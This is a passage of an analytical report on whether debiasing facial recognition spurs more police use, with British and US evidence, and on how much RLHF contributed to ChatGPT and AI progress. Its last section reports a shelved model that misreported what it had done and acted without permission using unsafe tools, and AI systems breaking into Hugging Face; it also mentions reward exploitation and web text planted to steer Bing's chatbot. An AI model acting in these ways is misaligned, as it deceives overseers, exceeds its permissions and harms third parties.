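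Ngo's story fits facial recognition less well. Buolamwini and Raji worked outside the companies whose products they audited, so they could publish their results and criticise the vendors. A vendor's employee who collects more varied training images is closer to the targeting engineer. The comparison with weapons is also loose for language models, because a working chatbot usually just answers a question, whereas a working missile always destroys something. Ngo's main fear about alignment research is closer to the part of his story in which investment pays for more powerful weapons than the ones the engineers set out to make safer.

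## Whether more accurate facial recognition is used more

Critics of debiasing expect police to use facial recognition more as it becomes more accurate, much as commanders in the weapons comparison might order more strikes once their missiles became more accurate. In the formula for total harm, this means that N, the number of uses, rises when e, the error rate, falls. Britain offers some of the best evidence on this, because several of its police forces publish counts of faces scanned and arrests made, and its government has paid for both accuracy tests and new cameras.

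### What would count as evidence

The accuracy and use of facial recognition have risen together for years, but in that time cameras also became cheaper, databases grew and governments changed. To show that accuracy caused some of the growth in use, a researcher needs a case where errors fell without those other changes, or a comparison between similar users with better and worse software. Suppose two police forces each run 1,000 searches a month. One installs a better algorithm, and its searches rise to 1,500. If the other keeps its old software and its searches still rise to 1,300, the better algorithm accounts for only about 200 of the first force's 500 extra searches.

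Heavy use can also make facial recognition more accurate. A police contract gives a company money, and sometimes data, to improve its software, so use and accuracy could rise together even if no buyer cared about error rates.

The people who decide how much to use the software also bear more of the harm from missed matches than from false ones. Reducing missed matches may therefore increase use more than reducing false matches of innocent people, which is the main aim of debiasing.

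Officials' explanations are weaker evidence than their actions, because a minister who praises a system's accuracy may be giving the reason for buying it or may only be answering critics.

### Live cameras in Britain

In live facial recognition, a camera on a van or lamppost scans everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If the software reports a match, an officer decides whether to stop the person.

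Police use of live facial recognition has grown quickly. London's Metropolitan Police reported 540 arrests using it in 2024, and 962 in the year to September 2025, according to its release *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Ten forces in England and Wales had used live cameras by December 2025, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). By the middle of 2026, the civil liberties group Statewatch named at least 13 in *England*. By then the government had promised 40 vans in addition to an earlier ten, enough for every force to have one.

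The Met has also begun to mount cameras on street furniture. It tried this in Croydon, in south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. Its release *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations. In June 2026 it announced similar cameras for the West End and Soho. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reported in October that the cameras on Oxford Street would start operating in December.

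The yield of these operations varies widely. The table combines the Met's Croydon results with Statewatch's figures for Essex and three other counts. *Commissioner hails cut in homicide rate and use of ‘facial recognition’* (Campbell-Lange, 2026) gives the totals for Westminster. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* lists each deployment separately, and the table adds up four of them. *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026) describes a trial by the railway police.

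| Where and when | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | About 2,700 |
| Manchester city centre, four deployments, December 2025 and January 2026 | 73,718 | 13 | About 5,700 |
| Westminster, 2025 | Over 1 million | 147 | About 6,800 or more |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | About 18,800 |
| British Transport Police trial, London | Over 500,000 | 0 | No arrests |

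False alerts were very rare in these operations. The Met reports one in Croydon, British Transport Police had one, and the four Manchester deployments had none. But the Croydon operation led to an arrest for every 2,700 faces, while the railway trial led to none. A deployment's usefulness to the police evidently depends on more than a low rate of false alerts, including how many wanted people pass the camera and who is on the watchlist. Missed matches could explain part of the difference, but the police cannot count them because nobody knows which wanted people walked past unrecognised.

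Statewatch points out that the Met had not published its full evaluation of Croydon when it announced the single false alert. Statewatch also repeats a figure of 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026, which looks too low. *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*, an earlier Met release, reports 100 arrests in the pilot's first three months alone, and the total in Croydon had reached 173 by the end of March.

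The police have also found new uses for the cameras. In May 2026 the Met used them for the first time in policing a protest, a march organised by the far-right campaigner known as Tommy Robinson. At that summer's Notting Hill Carnival, officers used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaking the conditions they were under. The other 79 stops were checks on people the software had apparently identified correctly. A reformist may think such checks worthwhile, while an abolitionist will count them as surveillance that a less accurate system could not have supported.

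### The reasons officials give

British officials cite accuracy. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on live facial recognition for the Met and nationally, said the Croydon cameras had found wanted people "with exceptional accuracy". The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that in October 2025 the Met said it would be "scaling up" and that no false alert in the past year had led to an arrest. Eight of the ten people who had set off false alerts were Black. Ten cases are too few to show how biased the software is without data on who walked past the cameras, but the ratio is awkward for a force that presents its errors as solved.

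The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) announced that a new algorithm for searching police photographs was "highly accurate and without bias" and that forces could start using it in 2027. It also mentioned £11 million for more live camera vans and said that the algorithm in government-funded vans had already been independently tested.

British officials seldom gave accuracy as their main reason for expanding live facial recognition. Statewatch traces the growth in live cameras to the riots of summer 2024, after which the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised wider use of the technology. Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, argued in June 2026 that policing would "fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). The Met's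 release *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* justified the West End cameras by the success of the Croydon pilot and by high crime in the West End. The main successes it cited were arrests and a 10.5 per cent fall in crime from a year earlier. Without a similar town centre for comparison, nobody can tell how much of that fall the cameras caused.

The law also mattered. The Met announced its West End plan two months after the High Court upheld its policy on live facial recognition, a ruling that opponents planned to appeal. Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* and Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* (2026) both connect the two events. In its 2025 consultation, the Home Office said algorithms had become faster and more accurate, but it identified existing legal rules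 as the obstacle because they did not give police "sufficient confidence to use" the technology "at significantly greater scale". A Home Office statement quoted in Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* said new laws would let all forces use the technology "with greater confidence and more often".

Staff can also monitor fixed cameras remotely, which frees the Met to send its vans elsewhere. The Met could therefore scan more faces even if the algorithm never improved.

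Accurate software has so far not been enough to bring live facial recognition to Scotland. Police there could presumably buy the software other forces use, but *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reports that the Scottish government wants to make sure the technology is lawful before any deployment begins.

### What police did when matches became scarcer

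British detectives also use retrospective facial recognition, which searches stored photographs for someone filmed at a crime scene. Their main tool is the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million photographs of people taken into custody. Its use is the closest thing in the British record to an experiment on how police respond to error rates, although the change was to a setting, not the algorithm.

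Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that in September 2024 police chiefs learned from the National Physical Laboratory, a government measurement institute, that their facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But it also cut the share of searches that returned any possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit", and the Council reversed the order the following month.

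At 25,000 searches a month, roughly the rate in late 2025, the looser setting would return a possible match in 14,000 searches and the stricter one in 3,500. Many of the results lost at the stricter setting would have been wrong, but some would have been right, and a detective could not tell which. The police chose the looser setting, which gives more false matches, because they thought it also gave them more suspects.

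The police forces' choice counts against a simple version of the critics' claim, because reducing demographic disparities did not make the tool more attractive to them, and they fought to undo the change. It does fit the idea that police use the tool more when it produces more leads. A better algorithm could reduce false matches without losing leads, so that reducing bias would no longer make the tool less useful. The software's history gives some support for this. After an update in 2021, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches. Police ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, an average of about 6,000 a month, and by December 2025 they were running over 25,000 a month.

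Accuracy may explain part of that fourfold rise, but the government had also set out to increase searching. The Home Office says it commissioned the laboratory's tests in winter 2023 "alongside work to significantly increase" the use of facial recognition. The decision to expand therefore came before the results, and the searches continued after the results turned out to be bad. Monthly totals from before and after the 2021 update would help separate the effect of the better algorithm from that of the later effort to increase searching.

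In the laboratory's later tests, the false positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. Russell Webster reports that the rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent and that this type of software was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

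The government has since bought a replacement from IDEMIA. The Home Office says the performance of each bidder's algorithm was one of the criteria for awarding the contract. Accuracy therefore affected which company's software the police would use, but they were going to search the database whichever company won.

### Phones in the hands of immigration agents

In the United States, federal immigration agents scan faces with a phone app, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wants local police to do the same. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE plans to give an app that checks immigration status to possibly more than a thousand agencies. *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (Raw Story, 2026) puts the number at over 1,200 police departments in 32 states and describes a search against a database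 of 250 million. Some local police already had access by mid-June, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026).

The plan would give local officers technology that federal agents already use, so N could rise steeply with no change in e. It would expand who may search and for what purpose, namely immigration enforcement. The size of the database matters too, since an officer on the street would learn very little from an app that checks faces against a few thousand photographs.

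Greater accuracy may still have made such an app possible. The National Academies observed that better algorithms let operators search with poorer photographs. A picture taken on a phone in the street is usually much worse than a mugshot. This effect is hard to see in the figures because, once software is good enough for agents to want it, later growth in its use can depend almost entirely on policy.

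### Three studies of purchases, arrests and patents

Academic studies separate causes better than official counts do, but none of the best-known ones varies the accuracy of the software. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) examines why Chinese local governments buy facial recognition, matching records of almost three million government contracts with more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras.

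They then asked whether the purchases reduced later protest. To test this they used the weather, which affects whether people protest and which governments can't control. Simply comparing places would have been misleading, because governments buy the software where they expect trouble. Weather that usually favoured protest led to less protest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

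The study is strong evidence that political demand drives purchases, and fairly good evidence that the purchases helped governments suppress dissent. It does not show that governments would have bought more if error rates had fallen. It also supports the idea that use leads to improvement, since companies that won government contracts produced about 49 per cent more software over the next two years, including products for commercial customers. Accuracy and sales in China therefore rise together partly because the sales paid for new software.

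Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, compared more than 1,000 American cities. Where police used facial recognition, the gap between Black and white arrest rates was wider, with higher rates for Black people and lower rates for white people. The study is relevant to how much harm each use does, but it offers little evidence about what makes police use the software more, because it recorded whether a department had facial recognition and not how accurate the product was. False matches of Black people could widen the gap, and so could correct matches if police searched mainly for Black suspects. Departments that buy the software may also differ from others in ways the statistical controls do not capture.

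The third study, *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Nature, 2025), covers the research behind the products. Kalluri and colleagues traced papers from a leading computer vision conference to the patents that cited them, more than 40,000 documents in total. They closely read a sample of 100 papers and 100 patents and found that about 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents involved data about people. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, the number of papers linked to patents that could enable surveillance rose fivefold.

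Researchers who improve how computers see people can therefore expect some of their work to reach companies interested in surveillance. This is relevant to the fear that a method for improving one system will help somebody build a more powerful one. But companies patent many things they never sell, and they may cite a paper only to describe earlier work. The rise also partly reflects the growth of computer vision as a field. Kalluri and colleagues show one way better methods can spread, but not how much more surveillance a given gain in accuracy would bring.

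### When bias stopped a deployment, and when it didn't

If greater accuracy leads to more use of facial recognition, evidence of inaccuracy should sometimes reduce its use. The clearest British case is a 2020 Court of Appeal ruling that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court also found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force paused its deployments after the ruling.

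South Wales Police announced the return of its facial recognition cameras in 2023, after the National Physical Laboratory had tested the software for both South Wales and the Met. At the settings it recommended, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in the software's performance between racial groups or between the sexes. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) explains that both forces already knew from American tests that their algorithm performed well, but wanted to know how it behaved in real police operations. South Wales is the best example in Britain of the sequence that abolitionists fear, in which researchers show that a system is fair and police then switch it back on. But the test alone did not bring the cameras back, because the force also had to rewrite its policy.

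The halts by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft in 2020 and the order against Rite Aid also suggest that inaccuracy can reduce the use of facial recognition, though the three companies acted amid protests as well as evidence of bias. In South Wales and at Rite Aid, an outside body had the power to impose consequences for errors.

Where no outsider used such a power, inaccurate systems often stayed in service. The Met adopted live facial recognition even though nearly every identification was false in the early trials that Samudzi cites. The Police National Database kept its biased algorithm while the government prepared a replacement. In autumn 2025, the Home Office still had no record of the settings that forces used for live cameras, according to PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition*. Most forces used a threshold of 0.64 with an algorithm that the laboratory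 had tested. Essex and Suffolk used a different algorithm set at 0.55, which they said followed testing by the University of Cambridge. The two thresholds are on different scales, so 0.55 is not necessarily laxer, but Suffolk's policy allowed officers to go below it in an emergency such as a terrorist attack. If the government had made accuracy a strict condition for expansion, it would presumably have kept track of these settings.

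### How strong the link is

Accuracy seems to affect whether police can defend using facial recognition more than how much they want it. Demand has come mainly from riots, crime, immigration policy and, in China, protest. When accuracy does influence demand, police want the kind that produces leads. British police gave up a large reduction in bias to get more leads. But a good test result can remove an obstacle to using the technology, as it did in South Wales, and officials now routinely mention such results when they expand its use.

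So the critics are right that debiasing can help surveillance spread, but they have not shown that it usually causes much of the spread. In the invented example at the start of the report, an increase in use to 2.1 times its original level cancelled the benefit of cutting errors from 5 to 1 per cent. Searches of the Police National Database have grown about fourfold. If the invented harms applied to them, better accuracy would have to account for roughly a third of that growth to cancel its benefit. The British figures do not show whether it accounts for that much.

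The link between accuracy and use may become stronger. In its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office says it wants a statutory framework that supports police in adopting such technology while keeping safeguards. The government also intends to require independent testing for bias, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop forces that break the rules. Police could then use only an algorithm that passes, so reducing disparities would give them legal access to the technology. The same law could also make police stop using a bad algorithm, which police chiefs did not do when they learned of the bias in 2024.

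If forces adopt the replacement algorithm at different times from 2027, researchers could measure its effect properly by comparing the number of searches in forces that have switched with the number in those still waiting. They would also need to record the threshold each force chooses, and whether any extra searches concern the serious crimes that officials often cite or offences for which detectives would not previously have run a search.

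## How much RLHF contributed to the use and progress of AI

Police forces wanted facial recognition while it still made many errors, so better accuracy explains only part of its spread. Critics of RLHF see a closer connection between how well language models work and how widely they are used, because they credit RLHF with much of ChatGPT's success and therefore with the investment that followed. Whether they are right depends on how much RLHF adds to simpler tuning methods and how soon someone else would have developed it.

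### From ranked answers to a tuned model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, most of which came from its customers. The model then learned to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised tuning, and a developer can stop there.

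For RLHF, the contractors also ranked answers that the model had written. They saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and put them in order. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single score, r. For each comparison, training tries to reduce this quantity, known as the loss:

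loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

Here "better" refers to the answer the contractor preferred. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer. If the reward model scores one answer 2 and another 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that a contractor will prefer the first answer. If the contractor does, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the contractor prefers the second answer, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training changes the reward model more. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction.

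In the last stage, the main model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm, PPO, was largely John Schulman's work and was not specific to language or to alignment. The main model could learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model, which is only an imperfect substitute for a person. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised-tuned model that it started from:

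reward − β × log(p(new) / p(start))

The two values of p are the probabilities that the new model and the starting model give to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In an invented example, β is 0.1 and a sensible answer scores 3. The new model is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write it, so the penalty is about 0.3 and the answer is worth 2.7. A bizarre answer scores 3.2, but the new model is 1,000 times as likely as the starting model to write it, so the penalty is about 0.7 and the answer is worth only 2.5.

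### What InstructGPT showed

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85 per cent of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71 per cent of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples of how to follow instructions. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's.

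These gains took little computing. Supervised tuning of the largest model used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second) and the reinforcement learning used 60, together less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used in the original training of GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT as the default for customers, said that such a small amount of training could teach the model little that was new, and that it mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users had struggled to bring out. OpenAI also called this the first use of its alignment research in its product.

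RLHF could make a model much more useful without making it much more capable. If it sped up the development of more powerful models, it probably did so mainly by attracting money and attention. Ouyang and colleagues gave companies a reason to be interested when they found that tuning a model improved its helpfulness more than making it a hundred times larger. They concluded that, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought, aligning existing models was a better use of money at the time than training larger ones.

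The evidence for that comparison was that the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a model with 175 billion. In *What just happened?*, Ngo uses this result to argue against Christiano's claim that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with supervised tuning alone. Ngo says that the larger model had already had supervised tuning, and cites the InstructGPT paper's opening chart. If so, RLHF would have made up for a hundredfold disadvantage in size against a model with supervised tuning.

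Ngo seems to have misread the chart. It includes a supervised-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, but only as the baseline against which the contractors compared every other model. The model that did worse than the small InstructGPT was "the 175B GPT-3", according to the caption, and the text explains that GPT-3 was not tuned on human data. The result therefore measures the combined effect of supervised tuning and RLHF, and doesn't show how much RLHF alone added.

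A less famous but more relevant figure in the paper is that contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the large supervised-tuned model 73.4 per cent of the time. That is a difference of about 1 point on the reward model's scale, as in the example above. The 85 per cent preference for InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 is a difference of about 1.7 points. If such differences can be added, RLHF accounted for a little over half of the total improvement and supervised tuning for the rest. This rough calculation suggests that Ngo had a reasonable case, even though he chose the wrong evidence.

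The 73.4 per cent figure could exaggerate the benefit of RLHF, because some of the contractors who judged the answers had also provided the rankings used in training. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point to Ngo about the result he cited. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this by hiring other contractors who had produced no training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. A more serious limitation is that the supervised-tuned model had learned from only about 13,000 prompts, and a company without RLHF would presumably have paid for more and better examples.

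### Was it RLHF or the chat window?

Habryka and Christiano disagree about why ChatGPT succeeded. In the discussion below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka said that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that OpenAI had made the underlying model considerably more capable since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was trained to hold a conversation and was easy for the public to use, whereas earlier models had been aimed at developers. Few people had noticed how much language models had improved, so ChatGPT came as a surprise.

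Christiano compared two models that OpenAI sold to developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, to isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had trained the first with supervised tuning and the second with RLHF, and he had seen comparisons suggesting "real but modest" differences. One commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better from the day it came out. ChatGPT also had training in dialogue, so this doesn't directly contradict Christiano. Another commenter thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003, but more annoying.

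The comparison is an imperfect measure of RLHF's effect. OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data. Text-davinci-002 had also learned partly from human ratings, because its supervised tuning used answers that reviewers had rated highly. Some people call any training on human ratings RLHF, while others reserve the term for reinforcement learning with a reward model. Text-davinci-002 is a fair example of what OpenAI could have done without the reinforcement learning stage, but it might not have existed in that form without any research on learning from human ratings.

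Habryka thought that good examples for supervised tuning would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave developers finer control, for instance over whether a chatbot said anything controversial, which he saw as the main problem with earlier chatbots. Someone replied that the main problem was that the underlying models were much weaker. Another commenter guessed that RLHF improved a model's good answers only modestly but did more to reduce how often it gave bad ones. A programmer who asks for five answers and keeps the best may not care about the bad ones, but a large company that answers millions of strangers does. Average preferences could therefore understate how much RLHF mattered to a company deciding whether to launch.

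ChatGPT's success may have required both the chat window and RLHF. A commenter pointed out that if neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each founder's counterfactual impact is everything the company achieved, and the two impacts add up to twice that. Similarly, even if Christiano shows that ChatGPT would have failed without its free and simple interface, RLHF may still have been indispensable. To argue that RLHF contributed little, he also has to claim that supervised tuning on good conversations would have worked nearly as well.

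### The Sydney chatbot

Microsoft seemed to test that claim by accident in February 2023, when it released a Bing chatbot that became known as Sydney. The chatbot gave hostile and erratic answers. Habryka took Sydney as evidence of what the next best method after RLHF produces, and called the result "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave it with far worse failures than ChatGPT. Ngo also uses Sydney as evidence that RLHF was important for making ChatGPT pleasant to use.

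This argument depends on how Microsoft trained Sydney. Ngo states that it had no RLHF, but Habryka, who also made this claim, said he was relying on a guess by the writer Gwern. Even if Gwern was right, Microsoft may have done the supervised training badly. One commenter noted that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although neither had used RLHF. Habryka conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical.

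Sydney also searched the web, which ChatGPT at first did not do. Users put text online for Sydney to find, to try to steer its answers, so some of its behaviour may have come from the search function. Sydney shows that a strong language model can still make a bad product, but it is weak evidence about what careful supervised tuning could have achieved.

### Who else would have built it

Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, how much difference the early researchers made depends on how soon someone else would have developed it. Habryka observed that no company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, although GPT-3 had been available since 2020. He excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow also gives little support to Christiano's position, because Irving, who worked on it, had come from OpenAI too.

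Christiano thought that if RLHF had not existed, Schulman's team would have built it or something equally good. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, and Christiano believed he would have turned to language models after GPT-3 either way. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

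Other research gives Christiano some support. Ouyang and colleagues cite several earlier projects that used human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation and story writing, so the idea was not new. Other researchers had independently tuned language models to follow instructions without RLHF, using collections of academic tasks called FLAN and T0. When OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on these collections, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly four times out of five. The academic tasks were mostly easy for a computer to mark, such as classification, whereas more than half of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. A company with paying customers would probably have noticed this mismatch and then asked people to write or judge open-ended answers.

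Somebody would therefore probably have developed RLHF within a few years. Habryka's evidence makes it less likely that a competitor would have done so within a few months of OpenAI.

### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano at first found this unreasonable, but the two then realised that they meant different things by investment. Habryka was counting everything that companies such as Google and Microsoft spent on AI, as well as money for start-ups. He put the worldwide total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano said he could probably accept the $10 billion estimate, which is 2 to 5 per cent of that total.

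Habryka justified the $10 billion figure by reasoning that investment might vary by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation might depend on which products succeeded. That put the variation due to products at $50 billion to $125 billion, so ChatGPT needed to account for 8 to 20 per cent of it. He thought this plausible for the most successful AI product so far. After analysts estimated that ChatGPT had gained 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

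Christiano guessed that a lasting increase of 2 to 5 per cent in investment might bring very powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and that a one-year increase would do so by less than a week. If progress were proportional to spending, an extra 2 to 5 per cent in one year would add about 1 to 2.6 weeks of progress. His lower figure makes sense if extra spending has diminishing returns, because the best researchers are already employed and some work cannot be hurried. Allowing for other effects, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

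Habryka guessed that each dollar ChatGPT attracted would do three to five times as much to bring powerful AI closer as a dollar of ordinary AI investment, because much of the money would go directly towards that goal. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he also allowed for further investment that the first $10 billion might attract and for a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies.

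| Assumption | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | About $10 billion | About $10 billion |
| Effect of each extra dollar | About average | 3 to 5 times average |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's effect due to RLHF | Small | At least half |

The last row matters at least as much as the multiplier. If RLHF caused half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's estimate implies that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by four to eight weeks. Christiano gave no percentage, but if we read his "very similar" as leaving a tenth of the effect to RLHF, his estimate implies less than three days. Habryka's figure is at least ten times Christiano's, although both accept the same $10 billion.

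In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020. This matches his statement that he may have brought powerful AI forward by "a few days", since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. He still put himself among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten.

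Both men presented their figures as guesses, and the figures depend on how much later the public would have noticed the progress in language models without ChatGPT. Christiano expected that this would have happened when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the investment boom forward by at most 15 weeks, and powerful AI by less, since research was already under way. But OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 too. Without it, GPT-4 might also have been released in a form that few people wanted to use, and the delay could have been longer.

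AI spending has since grown enormously. According to a figure Ngo cites, AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. This makes the small chance Habryka gave to a transformed race look more important than it did in early 2023. It does not show that ChatGPT caused the boom, because the models also became far more capable, and investors might have reacted to that a few months later even without ChatGPT.

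Habryka also worried about effects not measured by how many weeks RLHF saved. He thought ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, that both were less careful than the companies then in the lead, and that they would make AI harder to regulate. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome regulation that smaller competitors cannot afford. Someone who cares most about which companies are racing could regard RLHF as a serious mistake even if it saved those companies only a week.

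### What reasoning models owe to RLHF

Habryka and Christiano argued mainly about money. RLHF may also have contributed to progress through its methods, because developers of newer models rely heavily on reinforcement learning. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Developers typically train such models by giving them mathematics problems or programming tasks, checking the answers automatically, and making the lines of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

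This training resembles the last stage of RLHF, but an automatic check replaces the reward model. For example, a program might earn 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Some developers also keep the penalty for drifting from the starting model. But while RLHF teaches a model to produce answers that people like, training on checkable problems can teach it to solve problems it could not reliably solve before. OpenAI's description of RLHF as unlocking existing abilities therefore does not straightforwardly apply to reasoning models.

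The developers of reasoning models probably gained some practical knowledge from earlier work on RLHF. When Irving's team at OpenAI first applied RLHF to language models, in work it finished in 2019, it had to build a lot of software to train and run them. Later teams could draw on that experience. This supports the critics' claim that alignment researchers helped develop tools that others could use to improve capabilities.

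However, reinforcement learning with an automatic score had long been standard in games, and early RLHF researchers borrowed the idea from there. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a developer could skip both human rankings and supervised tuning. It trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, directly from a raw language model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. A capabilities researcher could have tried this without knowing about RLHF, though making reinforcement learning work on such large models might have taken longer.

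RLHF's effect on AI progress through reasoning models is harder to estimate than the effect of ChatGPT, and it could be larger. If experience with RLHF brought powerful AI forward by even a month in this way, that would match or exceed Christiano's estimate for the release of ChatGPT. The effect could also be close to zero, if the engineers who scaled up language models would have solved the same problems as soon as they needed to.

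### When a failed alignment test stops a release

In 2023 Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", but that it would matter more with time. He also thought it would become more certain that companies would do the work themselves as its commercial value grew. By 2026 a company could lose a product launch over poor alignment.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of alignment test. It was less honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking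 permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI decided instead to work on making later models safer, and Zeff reported that the company expected those models to be even more capable. The decision shows that a more capable model is not always ready to sell. Basic RLHF might not catch either of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, because a person who ranks finished answers may not know whether the model did what it reports.

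Releases can also be delayed for reasons other than alignment. In August, OpenAI slowed work on the earlier GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" abilities in cyberattack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Making the model more obedient would not necessarily have removed that concern, which was about what the model could do. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused the training of new models for two weeks after some of its AI systems broke into the company Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, and used the pause to improve monitoring and isolate its test environments.

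A model withheld from release can still speed up progress if the company's own researchers use it. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. If OpenAI applies that check strictly, poor alignment can delay both the product and the research that the new model would have assisted.

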